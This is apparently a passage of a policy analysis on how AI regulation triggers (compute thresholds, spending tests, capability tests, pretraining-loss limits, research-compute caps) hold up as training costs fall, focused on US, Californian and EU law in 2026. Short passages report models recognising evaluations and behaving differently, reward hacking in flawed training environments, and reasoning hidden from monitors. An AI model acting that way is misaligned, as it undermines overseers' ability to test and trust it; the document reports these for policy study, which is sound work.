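|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 480% | 48% | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) | 22% | 2.2% | 4.6 × 10^25 |
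| Late 2026 | About 10^27 | 10% | 1% | About 10^26 |

In 2023 no model on the market came near the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold has not changed, but three years later it is about where a one-tenth rule would put it. For a legislator who only wants to watch the leaders, it works better now than when the executive order introduced it, though it will become less suitable if the largest runs keep growing.

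The one-tenth rule has a drawback that Anthropic's December disclosure made more serious. The largest run sets the threshold for every company, including those that get more capability from each operation. Before Grok-3 came out in February 2025, the largest run in Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 operations, so a one-tenth rule would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it ninefold. A week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.4 × 10^25 operations, almost seven times the old threshold but below the new one. The law would no longer have covered one of the most capable models of that spring, because a competitor had used more computation.

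The US government tried a different link in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule that the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. The rule restricted the export of a closed model's parameters if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. It exempted models whose parameters anyone could download, and also exempted every closed model trained with less compute than the largest of those open ones. In effect:

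threshold = the larger of 10^26 and the compute of the largest open model

If a company had published the parameters of a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, the threshold for closed models would have immediately risen to that level. The reasoning was that restricting a closed model achieves little when foreign buyers can download an equally strong open model.

The link between the threshold and open models never had any effect. The largest open model in Epoch AI's list, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which was below the threshold. The Commerce Department then announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the framework, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The formula also measured a model's strength by its training compute, so it would not have raised the threshold in response to DeepSeek's V3, which had already come close to the frontier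 with about 3 × 10^24 operations.

### How many models each kind of threshold would cover

In the best-known forecast, from April 2025, Kumar and Manning compared fixed thresholds with thresholds set relative to the frontier. Their median estimate was that 165 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028 (range 103 to 306), and 81 would exceed the Diffusion Framework's 10^26 (range 45 to 148). They expected the number of models added to grow each year.

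Under a rule that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest run, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The count stays nearly constant because it depends on how each run compares with the largest, and that changes little when all developers' budgets grow. Epoch AI reached a similar result with a different method. It found that the distribution of training compute, measured relative to the largest run, has kept a fairly consistent shape since 2010, with a few very large runs and many small ones. It expects about 11 notable models within a factor of ten of the largest run in 2030, but the number could be 3 if only one or two companies keep investing, or 56 if many do.

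Epoch AI projected that around 30 notable models would exceed a fixed threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

Kumar and Manning's forecasts for the end of 2026 are almost due. Their medians are 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. Companies have disclosed too little for a firm count, but there is some evidence on each number.

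The forecast for 10^25 looks plausible. GPT-4 was the first model above that level, in March 2023. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above it, and another 22 that it thought were below but could not rule out. To reach the forecast of 77, the count of 33 had to more than double in the following 18 months, while companies' spending on computing was tripling or quadrupling every year.

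The forecast for 10^26 looks too high. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed only two models with estimates above that level, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and labeled the Opus 4 estimate speculative. Grok 4 followed in July. Forecasters expected leading companies to account for most of the growth after that, but one of them has disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26. If OpenAI and Google have become similarly efficient, the true number is probably closer to the 10 models in Epoch AI's most conservative scenario than to its median of 30.

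The frontier-relative forecast of 14 to 16 models a year fits the little evidence available. Epoch AI's list includes five models that companies released or announced in the first half of 2025 with training compute within a factor of ten of Grok-3's. Five more from those months have no numerical estimate. That makes 10 to 20 models a year, depending on how many of the models without estimates are also within a factor of ten.

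These counts include only new training runs. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, since DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. A law that counts each released version separately would cover many more models.

### The dispute over 10^25

In 2026 the argument about which way thresholds should move became a political dispute in Washington. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal published in June, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in American law. A government agency would review all the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic's reason was that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall.

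The FRONTIER Act followed a month later with the higher threshold of 10^26. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress, again with a threshold of 10^25.

Sacks attacked the bill the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He accepted that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

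The record supports part of his argument, since smaller companies have also trained models with more than 10^25 operations. About a dozen developers account for the 33 models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, including the French company Mistral and the start-up Inflection, which reported reaching 10^25 in 2023. At the middle of the cost range that Denain and Wu assumed, a run of this size costs about $26 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A threshold of 10^25 with no other condition would therefore cover many companies that are not generally considered frontier developers.

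However, Anthropic's June proposal also has a spending test of $1 billion a year. That sum would pay for about 38 such runs, so a company that meets the test is no longer small. MiniMax and Z.ai, which both train well-known models, each spent less than a quarter of that sum on research computing in the year for which figures exist. If the bill keeps the June proposal's conditions, Sacks's warning applies only to start-ups that have grown very large, and it depends mostly on his word "eventually".

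The FRONTIER Act is in one respect stricter on small companies than Anthropic's proposal. A start-up that trained a single model with more than 10^26 operations would have to file transparency and incident reports under the bill whatever its revenue, while Anthropic's proposal would exempt it until its revenue or spending passed the limit.

Sacks and Anthropic also disagree about what the threshold should track. Sacks compares it with the largest training runs, and by that standard Anthropic's proposed 10^25 is low, since the one-tenth rule would put the threshold at about 10^26. But 10^25 is fairly lenient relative to what models can do, because on all but the slowest published estimate of efficiency gains, a threshold would now have to be that low or lower to cover the abilities that the executive order's threshold represented. Anthropic's proposal would restore part of the original coverage,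 although it looks like an expansion to Sacks.

The leaked draft also drew criticism from people who want stronger rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for the outside evaluators who check AI companies, or for what counts as a safe model. Since the draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, he concluded that only Congress could make the rules stronger. Lowering the threshold below 10^25 would presumably also require Congress to act, which fits poorly with the yearly agency review that Anthropic had recommended four months earlier.

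Hashim attributes the rigidity to Anthropic's experience with a hostile executive branch. He quotes Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. This worry applies to any adjustable threshold, because an official who can change the number can also use it to favour or punish a particular company. Anthropic's June proposal asked for procedural and judicial safeguards against this.

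*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that Anthropic would rewrite the bill's section on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". The critics on the safety side did not object to the compute threshold, and Anthropic was still arguing for 10^25 in December.

### What it takes to keep a number current

An adjustment clause is useful only if the threshold can be changed faster than it goes out of date. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of k each year and a change takes T years, the threshold is off by a factor of k^T before the change takes effect. The FRONTIER Act's two-year review and 180 days' notice add up to about two and a half years, so a threshold would be off by a factor of about 16 if efficiency rises threefold a year and 88 if it rises sixfold.

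California could be quicker. If its legislature acted on a report in January and the change took effect the following January, the factor would be between 3 and 6. A European delegated act that met no objection could take effect within months of its adoption, although the Commission would first have to prepare it and consult experts. None of these procedures is fast enough to keep up with Anthropic's recent pace of improvement, if that pace reflects a real fall in the compute needed for each ability.

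Developers need to know the rules before they start a training run that costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The FRONTIER Act provides 180 days' notice before a new threshold takes effect. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5's training took at most 165 days, so a company could start and finish a run of that length within the notice period.

When a threshold rises, some companies are freed from duties they had prepared for, and they lose little beyond that preparation. When it falls, companies take on duties for models they planned under the old rule, some of which may already be on the market. A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot take them back. Lowering a threshold therefore requires a rule for existing models. When the EU's duties first applied, it gave companies two years to bring such models into line. A frontier-relative threshold avoids this problem because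 the record for the largest training run can only rise. The law might stop covering a model during training, but it would never start covering a model that had been outside it.

Lobbying is another reason the direction matters. Every review gives the regulated companies a chance to argue for a higher number, and they have more money and technical staff than anyone arguing for a lower one. The late change to SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act's increase-only rule show some of this pressure. A formula removes that argument from the yearly review, but companies would still have reason to argue over its terms, such as whether an unreleased model can set the record. Anthropic had three unreleased models in its December charts, and a law that ignored such models would base its threshold on old information.

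A regulator who wanted to lower the threshold would find some support in the industry. Anthropic is lobbying for a lower threshold, which its co-founder expects to affect it more than most companies. The proposal is not purely selfless, because a lower threshold would also bind Anthropic's competitors, and the financial tests would exempt most of the companies that might object.

Measurement is the greatest practical difficulty, especially for a falling threshold. To raise the threshold with the frontier, a regulator needs to know the operation count of the largest training run. Developers know their own counts, and those above the European threshold must already notify the Commission. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores on seven models with known compute, and the average error was a factor of 2.2. The method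 put two of the seven, Qwen-2.5 72B and Llama 3 70B, above 10^25 operations when both were below. Without a reporting duty, a regulator would have to set its threshold from estimates of that quality.

To lower a threshold in step with efficiency gains, a regulator needs to know how few operations a given ability now takes. Published estimates of the rate of these gains differ too much to settle this, and the companies with the best data keep it secret. Epoch AI recommends that regulators also check periodically which kinds of computing contribute most to ability.

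A regulator could set the threshold by finding the smallest training run that matches a chosen reference model, instead of using a yearly rate. For example, DeepSeek-V3 outperformed GPT-4 with about a sixth of the operations, which would have justified lowering a threshold based on GPT-4 from 2 × 10^25 to about 3 × 10^24. This method depends on the tests used to compare models, and developers can train a model to do well on a test without making it much more useful. But it requires only facts about particular models, which a regulator can demand and check.

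But those facts come from models below the threshold, and the American laws require nothing from the developers of those models. California would learn that a model trained with 10^25 operations had reached a dangerous ability only if the company or an outside tester chose to publish it. European regulators can learn more, because the European law's lighter duties begin at about 10^23 operations and include technical documentation that states the computing used in training. The Commission can ask for that documentation, so it could find out how large the leading runs have become and how little computing a model now needs to match last year's leaders.

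## Triggers based on company size, tested capability or training loss

To keep a compute threshold current, a regulator needs new information every year about models the law may not cover. Several proposals avoid this by basing legal duties on something other than training compute: the developer's size, the model's tested abilities, its pretraining loss, or the amount of computing a company uses for research. Falling costs affect each differently.

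### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that frontier AI rules should apply to the large companies that build the most powerful models. Lawmakers could identify those companies, they argued, by a measure of scale such as yearly spending on AI research and development. One reason they gave is that thresholds for individual models go out of date quickly. Another is that many of the dangers depend on how a company behaves across all its projects, including how well it protects its research secrets and what it lets unreleased models do inside its own systems.

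According to Anthropic's figures for 2026, most of its models took fewer than 10^26 operations, but the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, so any plausible spending test would identify it. A company that becomes more efficient stays above a spending threshold as long as it puts the savings back into research, as the leading companies have done so far.

A test based on company size misses smaller companies that later match the abilities of larger ones. An ability that took a $330 million training run in October 2023 may now take one of about $4 million, which a company with a yearly budget of $50 million could afford while staying far below a $1 billion limit. Size tests therefore rely on the biggest spenders reaching new abilities first, and they don't let a regulator track an ability once it has spread.

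Triggers based on company size also depend on which financial measure the law uses. California reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which spares start-ups but also well-funded laboratories that sell nothing. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product for sale. If such a laboratory trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, California would require basic transparency and incident reports but no published risk framework.

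The FRONTIER Act answers this with a spending test, though only in part. Above the basic duties, the U.S. House of Representatives text has two higher tiers, which look back over the previous 36 months and count a company together with its affiliates:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
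| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The bill counts spending whether a company books it as an expense or spreads it over several years, so a company can't drop a tier by changing its accounting. But a company must meet both the spending and revenue minimums to reach a higher tier. The revenue minimum for the middle tier is low, about $17 million a year, so it keeps few companies with sales out of that tier. A laboratory with no sales, however, would stay in the lowest tier even after spending $5 billion. Anthropic's June proposal would prevent this by requiring a company to meet only one of the two minimums.

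The $1 billion test may not exclude many companies at first. A developer that split its research computing the way MiniMax or Z.ai did would spend over $1.1 billion for each run at the American threshold. If chips become 1.41 times cheaper each year, the same work would cost under $600 million in two years, so more developers could cross the compute threshold while staying in the lowest tier.

A dollar limit on a single training run, like the $100 million floor in California's vetoed SB 1047, weakens faster than a compute threshold because both cheaper chips and better algorithms erode it. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the combined yearly gain from chips and algorithms is 4.2-fold, the effective compute that a fixed sum buys grows about 75-fold in three years, compared with 27-fold for a fixed number of operations.

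A threshold based on a company's total spending tends to catch more companies over time, because budgets are growing. If research budgets tripled every year, MiniMax and Z.ai would both pass $1 billion in under two years. The FRONTIER Act's rule that thresholds can only increase works poorly for the compute number but suits the dollar amounts, because inflation and growing budgets make a fixed sum easier to reach.

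### Testing what a model can do

A regulator could instead ask directly whether a model is dangerous. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two ways to do this. A capability threshold is an ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, that makes a model too dangerous to release without further safeguards. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, based on its likelihood and severity. For example, a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the probability that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

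Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. To illustrate the risks AI companies may be accepting, Koessler and her co-authors describe a model that adds 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000, to the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon. If an attack with that weapon would kill a million people, releasing the model would cause an expected 100 deaths.

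Engineers can estimate the risk of aircraft failure from decades of flight records, but nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted attacks. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They add that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to keep its risk estimates low, and that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

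A capability threshold does not go out of date when training gets cheaper. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen crosses the threshold whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^27. Falling costs can still make a test result go out of date, because a model that fails with a small amount of inference may succeed with more. Suppose testers give a model ten times the inference that a determined attacker could afford. If cheaper chips let the attacker buy 1.41 times as much inference each year, and nothing else changes, that margin lasts more than six years. A new method for prompting the model, connecting it to tools or training it further could use up the margin in weeks.

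Good tests are also slow and expensive. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes a test in which novices, some with access to the model and some without, simulate the main steps of a biological attack. The testers measure how much access raises the success rate. A regulator could not demand such a test from every developer, and falling costs keep increasing the number of developers whose models might need one.

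It is getting harder to prove that a model is safe with cheaper tests, such as sets of questions or programming tasks. A low score on a hard test used to set an upper limit on what a model could do. But models were close to exhausting METR's set of long tasks by early 2026, according to the LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026). METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. 机器之心 reports that, in Anthropic's audits, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest of the four models compared on awareness of being evaluated.

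Testing also happens late, when the trained model may already be at work inside the company or within reach of thieves.

The EU's AI Act combines tests with other evidence. When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, it considers the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's number of parameters, the size and quality of its training data, its training compute, the kinds of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model that deserves attention.

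Falling costs affect the criteria on this list differently. Better methods let developers build a capable model with fewer parameters and less training compute, so those two criteria become less useful, just as the threshold does. Benchmark results remain informative until models score near the maximum. Cheap models attract users quickly, so the reach criterion will cover more of them, including harmless ones. Because the Commission weighs the criteria together, it could designate a model like DeepSeek-V3 on its test results alone, but this flexibility also means that a developer can't know in advance whether its model will be designated.

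### Limiting pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that lies between compute and ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to compress a very large body of text, which is mathematically equivalent to training it to predict that text. Loss measures how well it does so:

loss = average of −ln(p)

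Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's title, is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity and loss are the same number. On OpenAI's sample of its own code, GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the correct token a typical probability of about 40% and 47%, respectively.

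Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a loss they will not go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example by finding a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's strongest internal model was at 0.732 in November. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured since February, the loss would reach 0.7 from there in about two and a half months.

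Loss has an advantage over compute as a trigger when costs fall. A developer that finds a better architecture or better data can train an equally good model with fewer operations, but the model's loss stays about the same. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models with the same loss did equally well on many tasks even when their sizes and amounts of training data differed. But they kept the training text, the architecture and the way of splitting text into tokens the same, and rival companies differ in all three.

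Those differences make a shared limit harder to set. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 2,000, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.50, and only the second falls below a limit of 0.7. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. A regulator could, for instance, calculate the loss per character on a common set of documents.

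Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit. His main evidence is that it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
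| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different data, so losses can be compared only within each company. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss was nearly the same for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A loss limit would have missed almost all of the progress that came from teaching models to reason.

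Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse and still get an equally strong finished model. It could change how it ends pretraining, add other training goals, or let the test text differ in format from the training text. Customers never see the loss, whereas a company that wanted a lower score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its measured loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

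Auditors would notice the missing letter, but subtler changes are harder to judge because a company might have honest reasons to adopt a new training objective or a new way of dividing text into tokens. Larsen and his co-authors think auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. Even so, Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures.

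Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards small models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Developers reward models in thousands of training environments, and a model trained hard on a badly designed one learns to maximise its score. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic compared four models given the same later training. Their misbehaviour scores, where lower is better, ranged from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2, with 3.10 and 2.79 in between.

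Kaplan calls that evidence preliminary, and Fable 5.2's awareness of being tested could explain part of its good score. OpenAI has the opposite fear, that stronger pretrained models will do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. Kaplan agrees this is happening but expects the monitors to improve too. Neither company has published an experiment that would settle which danger is greater.

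These objections carry different weight if the law uses loss to decide which models to examine rather than which to forbid. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's abilities but no maximum. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model deserves examination, but a high loss is no reason to exempt it. Examining GPT-4.5 would have had little downside for a regulator, but the regulator would have needed another trigger to find o3.

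Larsen, Lifland and Westover would welcome even the simple version of Pachocki's limit as a first standard. Their larger concern is that companies would keep discovering better methods that they couldn't use under the limit. If the limit ended, or a rival stole the methods, progress could catch up very quickly.

### Counting research computing

Those unused methods come from experiments, and no training threshold counts the computing that experiments use. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed measuring that computing directly. Under the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), each company would log everything its chips do, sort the work into categories and publish each category's share of the computing, which an independent auditor would check. Companies would then move computing away from making AI more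 capable and towards safety research and serving customers.

In their example, a company reduces the share of its computing used for capabilities research from 66% to 20%, counting customer use that feeds back into training as research. The share that goes to customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly improves itself.

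Larsen and Dean suggest that companies publish a report every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company classed as unrelated to capabilities. They want companies to include the reports in the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later in documents with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial filings.

A measure of research computing would cover a company that stays at the frontier without any large training run, which Kaplan thinks may become possible. Companies would also gain little from splitting one large run into several smaller ones or moving a model's ability into synthetic data, because the log covers all of that computing.

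However, a percentage cap weakens as total computing grows. A company that reduces capabilities research from 66% to 15% of its computing at first cuts the computing used for that research by a factor of 4.4. If its total computing grows fourfold a year, the amount returns to its original level in about 13 months, and by then better methods will get more out of each operation. Larsen and Dean intend the year's delay only to give governments time to agree on something more durable.

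The hardest part is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the most robust definition would count everything an AI company does, but would also discourage safety work. They propose a narrower definition that errs toward counting too much but leaves out work that uses little computing. Leaving out such work is reasonable for a cap on computing, though small experiments can still lead to valuable discoveries.

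Larsen and Dean admit that their basic method is not robust enough against a company that tries to cheat, for instance by renting chips elsewhere or labelling capabilities work as something else. They think auditors could hold the error to about 6% with further measures. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company under a 15% cap could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the rule allows.

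Companies can already produce at least some of these figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its computing, along with measures of how much of its research AI carries out and how well people oversee its AI agents. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company to check such numbers. These disclosures are voluntary, so the public learns only about companies that choose to make them.

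### Combining the triggers

Existing laws and proposals combine several of these measures, and how they combine them matters as much as the numbers they set. If a law covers only developers that meet every criterion, a developer can escape it by falling short on just one. If meeting one criterion is enough, the law misses less but covers more harmless models. The table applies the main combinations to DeepSeek-V3 and two invented cases: a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a laboratory that has no revenue, spends $1.2 billion a year and has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

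| Combination | Claude model | Laboratory without revenue | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: 10^26, then revenue for heavier duties | No report on this model | Basic reports only | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act: 10^26, then revenue and spending for heavier duties | No report on this model | Basic reports only | Nothing |
| Anthropic's June proposal: 10^25, and either revenue or spending | Covered | Covered | Nothing |
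| EU: 10^25, or designation by the Commission | Covered | Nothing until it puts a model on the EU market | Lighter duties unless designated |

The American combinations miss the Claude model because their size tests apply only to companies that have already crossed the compute threshold. Anthropic's proposal still requires a compute test, but its threshold is a tenth as high, which is low enough to catch the Claude model.

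Kaplan recommends keeping loss as an early warning and adding an overall capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions cover the gains that loss misses, but they require evaluators with access to unreleased models, which is practical at a few leading companies and impossible at hundreds. A law based on these measures would still need a simple rule to choose those companies.

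A regulator could use a low compute threshold as a first filter and reserve the expensive steps for later. For example, every developer of a model trained with more than 10^24 operations could have to submit a short form stating the model's training compute, its loss on a common text and its scores on a few standard tests. Companies that exceeded a revenue or spending threshold would also have to publish a safety framework and hire auditors. Any model with worrying scores, whoever made it, would undergo full tests for dangerous abilities, and its required safeguards would depend on the results.

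All three cases in the table would enter this system, along with many ordinary models. Based on Epoch AI's counts from 2025, a filter of 10^24 would have covered between 33 and a few hundred models. That number is manageable if the first step is a form with a few figures, but far too high if it is a safety framework with an outside audit.

The filter would also go out of date. Even if the compute needed falls only threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 will take 10^24 by about the start of 2028. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold or also cover models based on other evidence, as the EU does through designation. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3's parameters, so a regulator could test it without the company's cooperation, although by then it could no longer prevent the release.
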